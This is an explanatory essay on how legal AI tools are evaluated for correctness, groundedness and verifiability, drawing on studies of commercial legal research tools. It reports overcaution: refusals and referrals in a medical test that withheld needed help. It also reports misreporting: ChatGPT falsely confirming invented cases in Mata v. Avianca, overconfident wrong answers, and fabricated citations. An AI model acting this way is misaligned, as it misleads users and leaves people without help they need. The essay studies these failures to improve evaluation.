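# Correctness, groundedness and verifiability in high-stakes legal AI

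## What do correct, grounded and verifiable mean for a legal answer?

Legal AI tools are programs that use large language models to answer questions of law, summarise cases and draft documents for court. Their users include lawyers, judges and self-represented litigants, the people who conduct a court case without a lawyer. The answers usually cite statutes, rules and court decisions that a reader can look up. An answer can state the law accurately but cite a case that does not exist. It can also quote a real rule exactly and still mislead the person who asked, because a different rule governs that person's case.

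Three properties help distinguish these failures. An answer is correct if it states the law and the facts accurately for the question asked. It is grounded if the sources it cites or the passages the model received support it, even if those are the wrong sources. It is verifiable for a particular reader if that reader has the access, skill and time to determine whether it is right.

### Authority, citations and pinpoints

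Lawyers and judges back their statements about the law by citing sources of law, known as authority. *Introduction to Basic Legal Citation* (Martin, 2013) lists statutes, regulations and earlier appellate decisions as the usual kinds. Treatises and journal articles can persuade a court, but they are not law.

Legal citations exist so that other people can check a writer's sources. A typical case citation is *Cmty. for Creative Nonviolence v. Reid*, 490 U.S. 730 (1989), which refers to a case that starts on page 730 of volume 490 of the United States Supreme Court's reports. According to Martin, a citation has to identify the document and the part of it that the writer means, help readers decide whether to follow the reference, and let them find the document in whatever collection they have, which may not be the writer's.

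A judicial opinion can run to dozens of pages, so a careful writer adds a pinpoint (American lawyers also say "pincite"), which gives the page or paragraph said to contain the support. For example, "830 F.3d at 514" refers to page 514 of volume 830 of a series of federal appeals decisions. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes a 2024 case in which a federal court in Ohio warned a lawyer that it would disregard case citations without pinpoints.

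A legal answer also has to account for which decisions a court must follow, since a real decision on the right subject may not bind that court. *Which Court Is Binding?* (Wayne, 2025), a handout from Georgetown University's law school, explains the American system. Federal courts form three layers, with 94 district courts at the bottom, the courts of appeals in the middle and the Supreme Court at the top. A court must follow the higher courts that cover its territory. Everything else is persuasive, meaning it counts only as far as its reasoning convinces the court. A district court in North Carolina must therefore follow the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit but need not follow the Sixth Circuit, which binds district courts in Ohio. A court also follows its own earlier decisions unless it has a good reason, beyond disagreement, to depart from them.

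Each state has its own court hierarchy, and courts with the same name can sit at different levels. The Court of Appeals is an intermediate court in Virginia and the highest court in New York. Little of this shows in the wording of an opinion. A judge may have to follow one decision and be free to ignore another that discusses the same question in nearly the same sentences.

### How a tool produces a cited answer

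That is awkward for software that finds documents by their wording. Most of the tools at issue use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a test of research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, describes its two steps. In the retrieval step, the software typically turns the user's question into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, compares this with the documents in the collection and picks out the closest matches. In the generation step, it puts the question and the retrieved text into a language model's prompt, and the model writes an answer using both.

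Retrieval is attractive because it lets a model consult the relevant record, as in an open-book exam. Without retrieval, the model relies on a compressed memory of its training data. It will probably give the right year for *Brown v. Board of Education*, but for an obscure case it may produce a year that merely looks realistic.

But the source has to be the right one for the question. Magesh and colleagues note that the applicable rule varies with place and time, and that similar-sounding text may not apply if some special condition isn't met. They asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It returned a real decision by a different judge, *Luther v. Locke*, probably because the wording was similar. The plaintiff's name was William Luther, and the short order used the word "judge" nine times. A reader who clicked on the citation would have opened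 a genuine document. The legal tools in the study gave false or falsely sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of queries.

### What the benchmarks count

Even correctness has no single test. Magesh and colleagues mark a response as incorrect if it contains any factual error, but they count a true answer as correct even if it covers only part of the question. *Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026), a benchmark on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, requires the answer to entail an expert's reference answer, so an answer that omits half of it should fail. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses an automated grader that assesses only the final conclusion. If the authoritative answer is "Yes, if the claimant files within thirty days", the grader must mark "It depends on the facts" as incorrect. A correct conclusion with one false date in its explanation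 therefore fails Magesh and colleagues' test but could well pass this one.

Some systems abstain, meaning they decline to answer or answer only the part they can support. Magesh and colleagues put outright refusals in a separate category, neither correct nor incorrect.

Researchers disagree more deeply about groundedness, because they compare the answer with different things. Magesh and colleagues compare it with the sources it cites. They call a response grounded if its key factual propositions make valid references to relevant legal documents, ungrounded if those propositions have no citation, and misgrounded if there is a citation but the source does not support the claim or does not apply. For example, the statement that the Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision on that point, but misgrounded if it cites *Miranda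 v. Arizona*, a 1966 case about police questioning, even though the statement is still true. The *Miranda* reference is an unsupported citation, which means that the source is real but does not support the claim. A fabricated citation is a reference to a case, statute or quotation that does not exist.

Butler and Butler call an answer grounded if the passages retrieved for the model support it, whether or not those passages are relevant to the question. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a benchmark on Canadian case law, also compares the answer with the supplied context, and scores support from zero (none) to two (full). This is the ordinary meaning of "grounded" in computer science. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that they depart from it, because they want to judge retrieval and writing together, as a lawyer would experience them.

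The same answer can count as grounded under one measure but not the other. Suppose a tool retrieves a California decision for a question about Texas law, and the model summarises that decision faithfully and cites it. Butler and Butler would call the answer grounded, but Magesh and colleagues would call it misgrounded, even if Texas law happens to be the same. If the model instead ignored the retrieved decision and cited the right Texas statute from memory, Magesh and colleagues would call the answer grounded, while Butler and Butler would score it zero.

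In a third case, which matters most to someone who has to rely on the answer, a model follows its passages closely but cites none of them. The answer gets full marks when compared with the supplied passages, but the reader sees no sources, because the passages are in a prompt that the reader may never see. A high score of this kind is good evidence that the model kept to its material but weak evidence that anyone outside the system can retrace the answer. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GANDR*, try to solve this problem in their own system. They require every citation to resolve to a passage that the retriever returned, and a second AI component audits each claim with the same view that a human checker would have.

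### Why verifiability depends on the reader

An evaluator can score correctness and groundedness without knowing who will read the answer, but verifiability depends on the reader. In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) treat the trustworthiness of an answer as a relation between a particular user and a particular output. They call the user's practical ability to inspect, interpret and contest the basis of an answer "epistemic access", and argue that citations alone do not supply it. Even when the cited case is real, the reader still has to find the passage, decide whether it is the court's ruling or a remark without binding force, check whether the decision is still good law, and compare it with what the tool wrote. Lawyers do this as part of their job, but many other people cannot do it in practice, even though it is possible in principle.

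Checking a legal answer can also cost money. American judicial opinions are in the public domain, but Liu and colleagues note that PACER, the official system for federal court records, charges by the page, and that commercial databases can charge up to $100 per query. CourtListener, a free collection run by a non-profit, is incomplete and doesn't show whether a precedent still stands. Free copies sometimes lack the official page numbers, so a reader who has found the right opinion may be unable to confirm a pinpoint citation. Liu and colleagues think self-represented litigants are the most likely to use a language model for drafting, and these litigants are also the least likely to have a commercial subscription.

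Canada's legal profession maintains CanLII, a free database with judgments from all Canadian courts and generally complete coverage since 2001. An Ontario tribunal could therefore reasonably remark in 2025 that confirming a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". The same AI answer, with the same citation, may be more verifiable in Canada than in the United States.

When access is poor, a failed search also doesn't prove that a citation is fabricated. The test data of Liu and colleagues contained 132 genuine citations for which a CourtListener lookup returned nothing, and treating an empty result as proof of fabrication would wrongly flag all of them. Studies of checking therefore need to report the detection rate, which is the share of mistakes that a checker catches, separately from the false alarm rate, which is the share of sound citations or claims that it wrongly flags.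 Residual error is the share of answers that are wrong and remain uncaught after review.

### One question, four answers

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, show how a genuine, on-topic source can lead to a wrong answer. Their example is the question of how long a person has to appeal after losing a civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs in a federal district court.

The Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure govern procedure in the federal courts of appeals and were last amended in 2025, according to U.S. Courts' page *Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure*. The official text in the Fourth Circuit's *Rule 4. Appeal as of Right* (2026) confirms that the general limit for civil appeals is 30 days from entry of the judgment, under Rule 4(a)(1)(A). The first exception it lists, Rule 4(a)(1)(B), allows any party 60 days if one of the parties is the United States, a United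 States agency or, in defined circumstances, a federal officer or employee. The Department is an agency, so the answer is 60 days.

| | Grounded | Ungrounded |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | "60 days", citing Rule 4(a)(1)(B). The reader opens the rule and finds the 60 days, with "a United States agency" on the list of parties. | "60 days", citing an invented case or nothing. The reader finds no such case, or has nothing to open. |
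| **Wrong** | "30 days", citing Rule 4(a)(1)(A). The reader finds a real 30-day limit, and an exception that leads to the 60 days. | "30 days", citing an invented case or nothing. The reader finds no such case, or has nothing to open. |

When the answer is right and gives the right rule, the reader only has to recognise the Department as a United States agency, which a layperson can do in a few minutes on a free court website. The answer may still be incomplete. If someone files certain motions after the judgment, such as a timely motion for a new trial, the period runs from the order that disposes of the last such motion. An answer that doesn't mention this has an omission, meaning that it leaves out a relevant authority or fact and nothing in its text points to the gap.

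Suppose the tool now answers "60 days" and cites *Tolliver v. Department of Veterans Affairs*, 1187 F.3d 412 (4th Cir. 2009). The case is invented for this example, and the F.3d series ended at volume 999. A lawyer with a commercial database will soon find that the case does not exist, but will have learned nothing about the deadline and must start the research again. A less experienced reader might even conclude that the 60 days are false too, and discard a correct answer. An answer with no citation avoids the false reference but leaves the reader with the same work. Magesh and colleagues would label the uncited answer incomplete and the one with the invented case a hallucination, although both state the law correctly.

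If the tool instead answered "30 days" and cited *Tolliver*, the search would return the same empty result. The citation therefore can't help the reader tell the false deadline from the true one. Only independent research can, and it would lead the reader to Rule 4, which the tool should have cited.

In the wrong answer with a real rule, by contrast, Rule 4(a)(1)(A) exists, concerns deadlines for civil appeals and contains the number 30. Taranukhin and Shwartz observe that the citation passes checks for existence and topical relevance. It lacks legal warrant, which requires a source that exists, is current, applies to the situation, has the legal force claimed for it and supports the claim. The same answer with the same citation would have been a sound starting point if the opponent had been a private company.

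Whether this answer counts as grounded depends on what text the model received. If retrieval returned only the words about 30 days, the passage supports the answer. If it returned all of Rule 4(a)(1), a strict grader would say that the text contradicts the answer. Magesh and colleagues would not grade this answer for groundedness, because they assess groundedness only for correct answers.

How much of the rule a tool displays also affects whether the reader can catch a mistake. In the full text, the exception comes before the 30-day limit, and the 60-day provision is in the next paragraph. If the tool displays only the fragment with the 30 days, it appears to confirm the wrong answer. An appellate lawyer would probably catch the mistake from memory either way. A self-represented litigant, as Taranukhin and Shwartz warn, may treat the answer as the best legal guidance available. If that litigant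 asks on the fortieth day after the judgment, they will likely give up with twenty days left to appeal.

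## Why might a wrong answer that can be checked be safer than a right one that cannot?

Of the four answers about the appeal deadline, "60 days" with an invented case is right, and "30 days" with Rule 4(a)(1)(A) is wrong. A simple accuracy score favours the first answer, even though a reader can find the mistake in the second by opening Rule 4. Butler and Butler argue that the verifiability of a legal conclusion often matters as much as its truth, "if not more so". They say that an untrue but verifiable conclusion "can always be proved to be false", while a true but unverifiable one "can never be proven to be true".

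They make this remark to justify a scoring rule. In their benchmark, they sort failures into hallucinations, retrieval errors and reasoning errors, checking for hallucinations first. An answer that the retrieved passages don't support counts as a failure even when it is correct. Qian and colleagues also don't count a right conclusion as correct in their tests if any of its citations fails to match a retrieved passage.

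In their conclusion, Butler and Butler repeat the argument but replace "verifiability" with "groundedness". An answer can be grounded without being verifiable, so the argument supports a groundedness score only if grounded answers also let the reader see what they are based on. Butler and Butler disclose that they founded Isaacus, the company that made the best-performing retrieval model in their test. This commercial interest is a reason to read the argument closely, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

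### The argument in full

Butler and Butler state only the second and third of these premises. The others are needed to reach their conclusion.

1. A reader has to decide whether to act on an answer without already knowing whether it is right.
2. If the answer is wrong but verifiable, the reader can discover the mistake before acting.
3. If the answer is right but unverifiable, the reader cannot establish that it is right.
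4. In high-stakes legal work, nobody should act on an answer that they cannot establish to be right.
5. So a verifiable wrong answer need cost no more than the time it takes to check and correct, and an unverifiable right answer brings no benefit that the reader can properly use.
6. Therefore, in high-stakes legal work, verifiability matters at least as much as correctness.

The argument depends heavily on premise 4. People often act on a chatbot's unverified answers about recipes or films, and they rarely lose much by it. Anyone who accepts the argument therefore has to explain why legal work is different. There are three reasons to think it is: people can find the errors in a checkable answer, lawyers can only use conclusions that legal authority supports, and someone has to answer for what goes to court.

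### Finding the errors

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives a general account of when a person benefits from a program's advice. In its main example, a program reports that a maze has a route to the exit. If the program gives only that answer, the person has to trust it blindly, ignore it or solve the maze themselves. If it also draws the route, the person can trace the line in a few seconds and only has to solve the mazes that the program got wrong. The person and the program together can then do better than either alone, even if the program is less accurate than the person.

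Checking an answer in legal research can be faster than finding one. Finding the right rule among thousands of statutes and decisions may take hours, while reading the paragraph that a tool points to takes minutes. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, for which finding a solution probably takes exponential time but checking a proposed one is quick.

Fok and Weld reviewed experiments on 29 decision tasks in which people received a program's advice with an explanation. In five tasks the explanation let people verify the advice, and in all five the person and program together outperformed either alone. They did so in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three people did as well without the explanation, when they saw only the program's recommendation and its confidence score. However, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations counted as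 enabling verification, and none of the tasks was legal research.

### Needing authority

A lawyer also needs support for an answer in order to use it. In *Authority and Authorities*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (2008) observes that law relies on the source of an idea, as opposed to its content "(or even the correctness)", much more than mathematics or science do. In 1916, for example, Judge Cardozo held in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* that a manufacturer could be liable to consumers who had no contract with it. Lower courts in New York then had to follow the decision because of the court that made it, whether or not they found it sensible.

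By the same logic, even if the sentence "the deadline is 60 days" is true, a judge's reason to accept it is Rule 4(a)(1)(B), not the sentence itself.

A lawyer can also use the reasons for a conclusion to judge how far it extends. In *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), Schauer argues that a reason is almost always broader than the result it supports. Someone who carries an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that they would carry one on other days with the same forecast. When the California Supreme Court rejected a claim over a boy who died under a sand pile, it explained why sand piles in general do not count as an "attractive nuisance", so its reasoning applied to every other sand pile too. Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise. Other people will reasonably rely on it, so the court is presumptively committed to following it in later cases.

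The reason for an answer is more useful to a lawyer than the bare result. "60 days" is enough to answer one client's question, but a lawyer who knows that the deadline is 60 days because a United States agency is a party also knows not to assume the same deadline for the next client, who is suing a city.

The legal system tolerates some decisions without reasons. Juries don't explain their verdicts, and a trial judge may reject an objection with the single word "overruled". But those decisions bind people because of who makes them. A language model has no legal office, so a conclusion it gives without reasons has no authority of its own.

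The supporting reason doesn't have to describe how the model arrived at its answer. According to Schauer, lawyers commonly accept that judicial opinions often make a discretionary choice look as if earlier cases compelled it. Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, whether an explanation helps someone check the result matters more than whether it reflects the program's real process. If a tool produces "60 days" from memory and then finds Rule 4(a)(1)(B) to support it, the lawyer can use the answer just as well as if the tool had started from the rule.

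However, support is a weak sign that an answer is right. Schauer points out that, by convention, a citation often shows only that some court has said the same thing before, even if more courts have said the opposite. He likens it to the humorist Dave Barry's line "I am not making this up". If lawyers can find some authority for almost any proposition, as the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn suggested, then requiring citations rules out very few of them. American lawyers have an ethical duty to cite directly contrary authority that controls the case, but Schauer notes that not all of them comply. So although a lawyer can't use an answer without authority, finding authority doesn't show that the answer is safe.

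### Answering for the result

The third ground is accountability. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, analyses the New York courts' rules and guidance on AI. Since June 2026, New York judges have been able to adopt a model rule that requires anyone who uses AI for a filing to review the filing carefully and make sure it contains no fabricated material. A signature certifies that the review took place. As Williams explains, the signature makes the signer personally responsible for the filing, whatever the tool produced, but doesn't show that it was sensible to rely on the tool.

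A rule that holds the signer responsible for errors in a filing is fair only if the signer has a practical way to control the risk. If a brief cites page 514 of a decision for something that isn't there, the signer could have prevented the mistake by opening the page, and a court can later confirm this. If the tool gives a conclusion without a source to check, the signer is still responsible for it but can't control the risk without redoing the research. Self-represented litigants have the same duties where a judge adopts the rule, and Williams describes them as the users least able to verify what a tool gives them.

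### Where the literal version goes wrong

Taken literally, Butler and Butler's claim is too strong in both directions. A reader can sometimes prove a right answer even when the citation given for it is useless. For example, a lawyer who receives "60 days" with an invented case can still confirm the deadline in the Federal Rules. Butler and Butler are more careful elsewhere in the paper, where they say that readers cannot verify ungrounded answers "on their own".

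Someone can normally verify a true statement of settled law, because there is a statute, rule or decision that makes it law. The realistic problem is an answer that the particular reader can't confirm.

A reader cannot always show that an answer is wrong by following its citations. Williams distinguishes errors of commission, such as a misquoted source, from errors of omission, such as a missing case that controls the outcome. A reviewer can compare a quotation with the original, but can find a missing case only by redoing the work the tool was supposed to do.

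Suppose the maze has three exits and the question is which one is nearest. Fok and Weld expect that drawing a route to one exit would help very little, because the person would still have to work out the other two routes to compare them. Checking that a case supports a statement is like tracing one route, while checking that no exception or higher court displaces the case is more like establishing that the route is the shortest. Fok and Weld predict that showing the best route to each exit would solve the problem. The legal equivalent would be an answer that sets out the competing rules and gives the reason one of them applies.

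The defensible version of the argument is about how much effort checking takes and how likely people are to do it. Fok and Weld treat verifiability as a spectrum and argue that an explanation can help without settling whether an answer is correct, as long as it makes checking easy enough. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) tested how this effort affects overreliance, which means accepting a program's advice even when it is wrong. When the task was harder to do alone, people made more use of the explanations and overrelied less than people who saw only a prediction. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and overrelied more. A cash bonus for doing the task properly also reduced overreliance. They conclude that overreliance is at least partly "a strategic choice".

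In this version, premise 2 is that readers are more likely to catch a mistake when checking takes little effort. The conclusion is then that a tool that makes more mistakes can be safer than one that makes fewer, provided that readers catch enough of them with reasonable effort. Whether this holds for any two tools depends on how many mistakes each makes, how many of them readers catch, and how much effort the checking takes.

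### Calculating the trade-off

Williams borrows three measures of failure from risk analysis: how often it happens, how severe it is and how likely someone is to catch it before it does harm. Two formulas combine them:

residual error = error rate × (1 − detection rate)

expected loss = residual error × harm + cost of checking

Here, harm is the average cost of acting on one uncaught mistake, and expected loss is the average cost per answer.

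This example compares two hypothetical tools. Tool A is wrong 5% of the time, and reviewers catch 20% of its errors. Tool B is wrong 12% of the time, but reviewers catch 80% of its errors.

- Tool A: 5% × (1 − 0.20) = 4.0% residual error
- Tool B: 12% × (1 − 0.80) = 2.4% residual error

Tool B makes more than twice as many mistakes, but fewer of them survive review. To find the detection rate at which the tools are equally safe, set B's residual error equal to A's:

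12% × (1 − d) = 4%, so 1 − d = 1/3 and d = 2/3, or about 67%.

B is safer than A only above that rate. If reviewers catch only 50% of B's errors, its residual error is 6%, which is worse than A's 4%. The threshold also depends on how many of A's errors reviewers catch. If they caught half instead of a fifth, A's residual error would fall to 2.5%, and they would have to catch about 79% of B's errors to match it.

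The comparison assumes that an uncaught error does the same harm whichever tool it comes from. B loses its advantage if its uncaught errors are, on average, more than about 1.7 times as harmful as the other tool's (4.0 divided by 2.4). This could well happen. Karnatak and colleagues note that misapplied cases are harder to spot than invented ones, so B's reviewers are more likely to miss them.

### The cost of redoing right answers

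So far the example has ignored the right answers, which also take up reviewers' time. Fok and Weld describe advice that is "right for the wrong reason", meaning that the advice is right but the explanation is bad. A person may wrongly reject such advice. Even a person who avoids that mistake has to solve the problem from scratch and saves no time.

To account for the time that checking takes, suppose that Tool A gives only conclusions, so reviewers can check an answer only by redoing the research, which takes an hour and always gives the right result. If they redo one answer in five at random, they catch 20% of the errors, as assumed above. In 1,000 answers, they find 10 of the 50 errors but also redo 190 answers that were correct.

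Tool B cites its sources, and checking them takes ten minutes per answer. Reviewers catch 96 of its 120 errors and spend an hour correcting each one. Suppose they also fail to confirm 44 (5%) of its 880 right answers and redo those.

| Per 1,000 answers (illustrative) | Errors made | Errors left after review | Right answers redone | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A, redoing 20% of answers | 50 | 40 | 190 | 200 |
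| Tool A, redoing 52% of answers | 50 | 24 | 494 | 520 |
| Tool B, checking every source | 120 | 24 | 44 | 307 |

Reviewers can make Tool A as safe as Tool B, but only by redoing more than half of A's answers, nearly all of which were already right. Redoing every answer would remove all of A's errors, but the tool would then have no benefit. Williams cites this problem as the "verification-value paradox", in which the time a lawyer spends verifying the output often cancels out most of the time the tool saves.

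If reviewers redo only 20% of A's answers, they save about 107 hours compared with B but leave 16 more errors. B is then the better choice if an uncaught error does more harm than losing about 6.7 hours of a lawyer's time. A missed appeal deadline would easily do that much harm, but a slightly inaccurate background note might not. If reviewers catch only half of B's errors, B leaves 60 errors and takes about 271 hours, so A is safer and takes less time.

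### People who never check

One objection to the whole argument is that a right answer can help someone who never verifies it. If a litigant asks about the appeal deadline 40 days after the judgment, and the tool's answer is correctly "60 days" without a citation, the litigant can still file on day 50 and keep the appeal.

People who won't or can't check answers should prefer the more accurate tool. If nobody checks, the detection rate is zero, so the residual error equals the error rate, which is 5% for Tool A and 12% for Tool B.

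It can be reasonable to rely on a program without checking its answers. Fok and Weld distinguish two ways to judge reliance. It is appropriate in the "outcome-graded" sense if the advice turns out to be right, and in the "strategy-graded" sense if the program was more likely to be right than the person, given what was known at the time. In their example, a person is right 60% of the time and a program is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is uncertain, they should follow the program, even though it will occasionally be wrong.

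The litigant who filed on the fiftieth day was lucky, unless there was good evidence that the tool gets such questions right. The litigant would have trusted "30 days" just as readily. Judging whether trusting the tool was sound requires its error rate on that kind of question, and Williams argues that this evidence mostly doesn't exist for legal AI. A lawyer also has to put the answer in front of a judge, who will want authority for it. So the objection succeeds for an unrepresented person with a reliable tool and no means of checking, but it has much less force for a lawyer who has to sign a brief.

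### Checkable answers that nobody opens

More worryingly, people may not check answers even when they can. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates use nine AI systems and judge the accuracy of the answers. The students hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of the references in every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5.

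References that nobody opens may do harm. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a preregistered experiment with 4,927 people representative of the US adult population. Adding reference links to AI search results made people trust the results more, and it made no difference whether the links were valid, broken or invented. A misleading citation could therefore lower the detection rate if it reassures a reader who would otherwise have been suspicious.

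Checking the references seems to remove this effect. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people who checked citations trusted the answers less. When participants checked citations that the researchers had chosen at random, their average trust rating was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, and the difference was not statistically significant. The analysis included only 193 checked questions, and people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to check, so this is weak evidence that checking itself reduced trust.

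These findings don't refute the argument, but its defenders can't assume a high detection rate. There is some reason to expect lawyers to do better than these participants, who were students answering questions such as why leaves change colour in the fall, with nothing at stake. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people overrelied less when they had more to gain from getting the task right, and a lawyer who files an invented case risks sanctions. Other people can also check the citations. An opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to do so, and a judge's clerk may too, although by then the mistake may already have damaged the client's case.

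But a duty to check doesn't ensure that people do it well. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case that Williams discusses, a lawyer filed hallucinated material even though the firm's written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently. In a study of Indian contract law, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) found that 81.6% of respondents knew that submitting hallucinated cases could lead to contempt-of-court consequences, but 71.1% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI. Williams found no research on whether self-represented litigants can judge the quality of AI-generated legal writing.

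### Which failures become more acceptable?

If the defensible version is right, the users and makers of legal tools should be more willing to accept failures that readers can see. An invented case number is a bad mistake in a filed brief, but in a research memo that a lawyer will check before using, the lawyer loses a few minutes and has to repeat the research. A tool whose mistakes are visible may be preferable to one whose mistakes are somewhat fewer but hidden.

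Partial answers also look better when judged by whether a reader can check them. Suppose a tool says that the deadline is 60 days under Rule 4(a)(1)(B), but that it hasn't considered whether anyone filed a motion after the judgment. This answer might score lower on accuracy because it is incomplete. But the reader knows what still needs checking. Without the warning, they could find the omission only by redoing the research.

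Abstention is the clearest case. When a tool declines a question that it would have got wrong, the user has to do the research some other way but avoids the harm of an uncaught error. However, the user needs to understand why the tool declined. Karnatak and colleagues describe AVA-AI, a research assistant with more than 2,200 professional users. When its collection held about 50 reports, it abstained on 40–70% of questions, and users took this to mean that the system wasn't very capable. After the collection grew to more than 4,000 World Bank reports, it abstained on fewer than 10%, and users could read a refusal as a judgement that the evidence was insufficient.

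Abstention is much less attractive for people who have no other source of help. Karnatak and colleagues point to IatroBench, a test of medical advice in which models gave more complete guidance when a case came from a physician than when the same case came from a patient. Physicians judged many of the refusals and referrals harmful because they withheld necessary help, but an automated grader scored that kind of harm as zero in 73% of the responses that a physician had rated as harmful. A legal tool does something similar when it tells a self-represented litigant to consult a lawyer. Williams cites an estimate that low-income Americans receive insufficient help with 92% of their civil legal problems, so this advice is of no use to many of them. A referral that also named the rule to look up would be much better.

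Confident answers without support become less acceptable, even when they are right, because the reader cannot easily tell them from wrong ones. The tool's own confidence is a poor guide. John and colleagues tested three chatbots on 60 contract-law problems. The rate of high-confidence errors was 6.7% for ChatGPT, 15.0% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI, which often applied rules that Parliament had since amended. Meta AI's average stated confidence was 9.1 out of 10.

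Vendors may have little incentive to fix this, because a company that wants its users' trust would do better to add citations than to admit doubt. In Li and Aral's experiment, adding links made people trust the AI's answers more, even when the links were bad. Highlighting how certain the AI was made people trust its answers less, whether the certainty was high or low.

Asking the tool to confirm its own answer doesn't help either. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case, two lawyers filed a document citing non-existent cases that ChatGPT had generated. After others questioned whether the cases existed, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT if they were real, and it answered that they were. Karnatak and colleagues count the false confirmation as a second failure, after the fabrication. They argue that a system should refuse to confirm claims it can't substantiate and direct the user to an authoritative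 source.

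## How often do legal AI tools give wrong or unsupported answers?

The error rates of 5% and 12% for Tool A and Tool B were hypothetical. Researchers who test real legal tools mostly report higher rates. Their figures vary widely, partly because the tools differ and partly because some researchers count a whole answer as wrong if one sentence is false, while others score each sentence separately.

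### The first test of the big commercial tools

Magesh and colleagues ran the best-known test in spring 2024 and published it as a preprint that year and in a journal in 2025. The vendors have since changed their products, so the figures describe older versions. The study is still worth knowing in detail because it tested tools that lawyers pay for and the researchers read the cited sources themselves.

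They preregistered the study by depositing their 202 questions with a public registry before running the test, so they could not pick questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some of them from a bar exam course. Another 70, such as those about overturned cases, had answers that depend on place or time. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 rested on a false premise. One of these asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on someone's solar panels.

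The researchers asked three commercial tools and GPT-4 the questions, with GPT-4 answering without retrieval. They scored each answer by hand as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or an unsupported citation, incomplete if it was a refusal or lacked citations, and accurate otherwise. Another scorer, who hadn't seen the first scores, agreed with them on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers.

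| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the legal tools. *Rupp Pfalzgraf Cuts Motion Prep by 75% Using Lexis+ AI* (Blake, 2026) reports the study's figure for GPT-4 as 43%. Retrieval therefore seems to reduce hallucinations, but it was far from eliminating them. With only 202 questions, each rate has a margin of error of roughly five to seven percentage points.

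Ask Practical Law AI often failed to give a usable answer, which is the only reason it looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last column. If we leave out incomplete answers, it hallucinated in about 46% of the rest, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI. Westlaw wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. Longer answers take more time to check and contain more statements that could be false, and one false statement was enough to fail an answer.

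A correct answer with the wrong support also counted as a hallucination in the study, as with its hypothetical answer that cites *Miranda*. A real answer from Ask Practical Law AI has since come close to this. The tool stated that the law can bar a person under a domestic-violence restraining order from buying a gun in the Fifth Circuit. The article it cited was about *United States v. Rahimi*, in which the Fifth Circuit had held the federal ban unconstitutional, so the answer was wrong at the time. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024, which made the answer correct, but the cited article still didn't support it.

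In an answer about police searches of cars, Lexis+ AI described a California decision, *Arturo D.*, as good law and cited in support *People v. Lopez*, the case that overruled it. A reader would have found the mistake by opening *Lopez*, but not by confirming only that the case exists and concerns car searches.

Westlaw sometimes made this kind of mistake harder to find by stating rules from overruled cases without citing the cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect the tool added citations after writing the text and left out any case that Westlaw's own system flags as bad law. If so, a feature meant to prevent citations to bad law also removed the reader's best clue that the statement was false.

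### Which product did they test?

The first version of the preprint, from May 2024, compared LexisNexis's general research tool with Ask Practical Law AI, which draws only on a collection of how-to guides, templates and checklists. This version did not include Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. The legal technology site LawNext reported complaints that the two tools compared were too different for a fair comparison. Thomson Reuters said that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for research into primary law, and that AI-Assisted Research was "the right tool for this work".

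The critics had a good point. One failure the study featured prominently was a response to a question about why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, when she had joined the majority. Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker put the same question to the Westlaw tool, which correctly answered that she had not dissented. The preprint also quoted a Thomson Reuters executive's claim that retrieval cuts hallucinations "to nearly zero", without mentioning that he was talking about the product the researchers hadn't tested.

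Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to its Westlaw tool, and that this secrecy was part of the study's subject. The company then granted access, and the researchers ran the questions on the tool between 23 and 27 May. It gave accurate answers about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw’s AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that the tool's hallucination rate was also nearly twice that of Lexis+ AI.

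Thomson Reuters disputed this result as well. According to an article that Practice Source reposted, Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, said internal testing showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". Both figures could be true, because Magesh and colleagues chose hard questions on purpose. They say their rates don't estimate how often the tools fail on the questions lawyers ask every day. Only the vendors know what those everyday questions are, so nobody outside Thomson Reuters can check the 90%.

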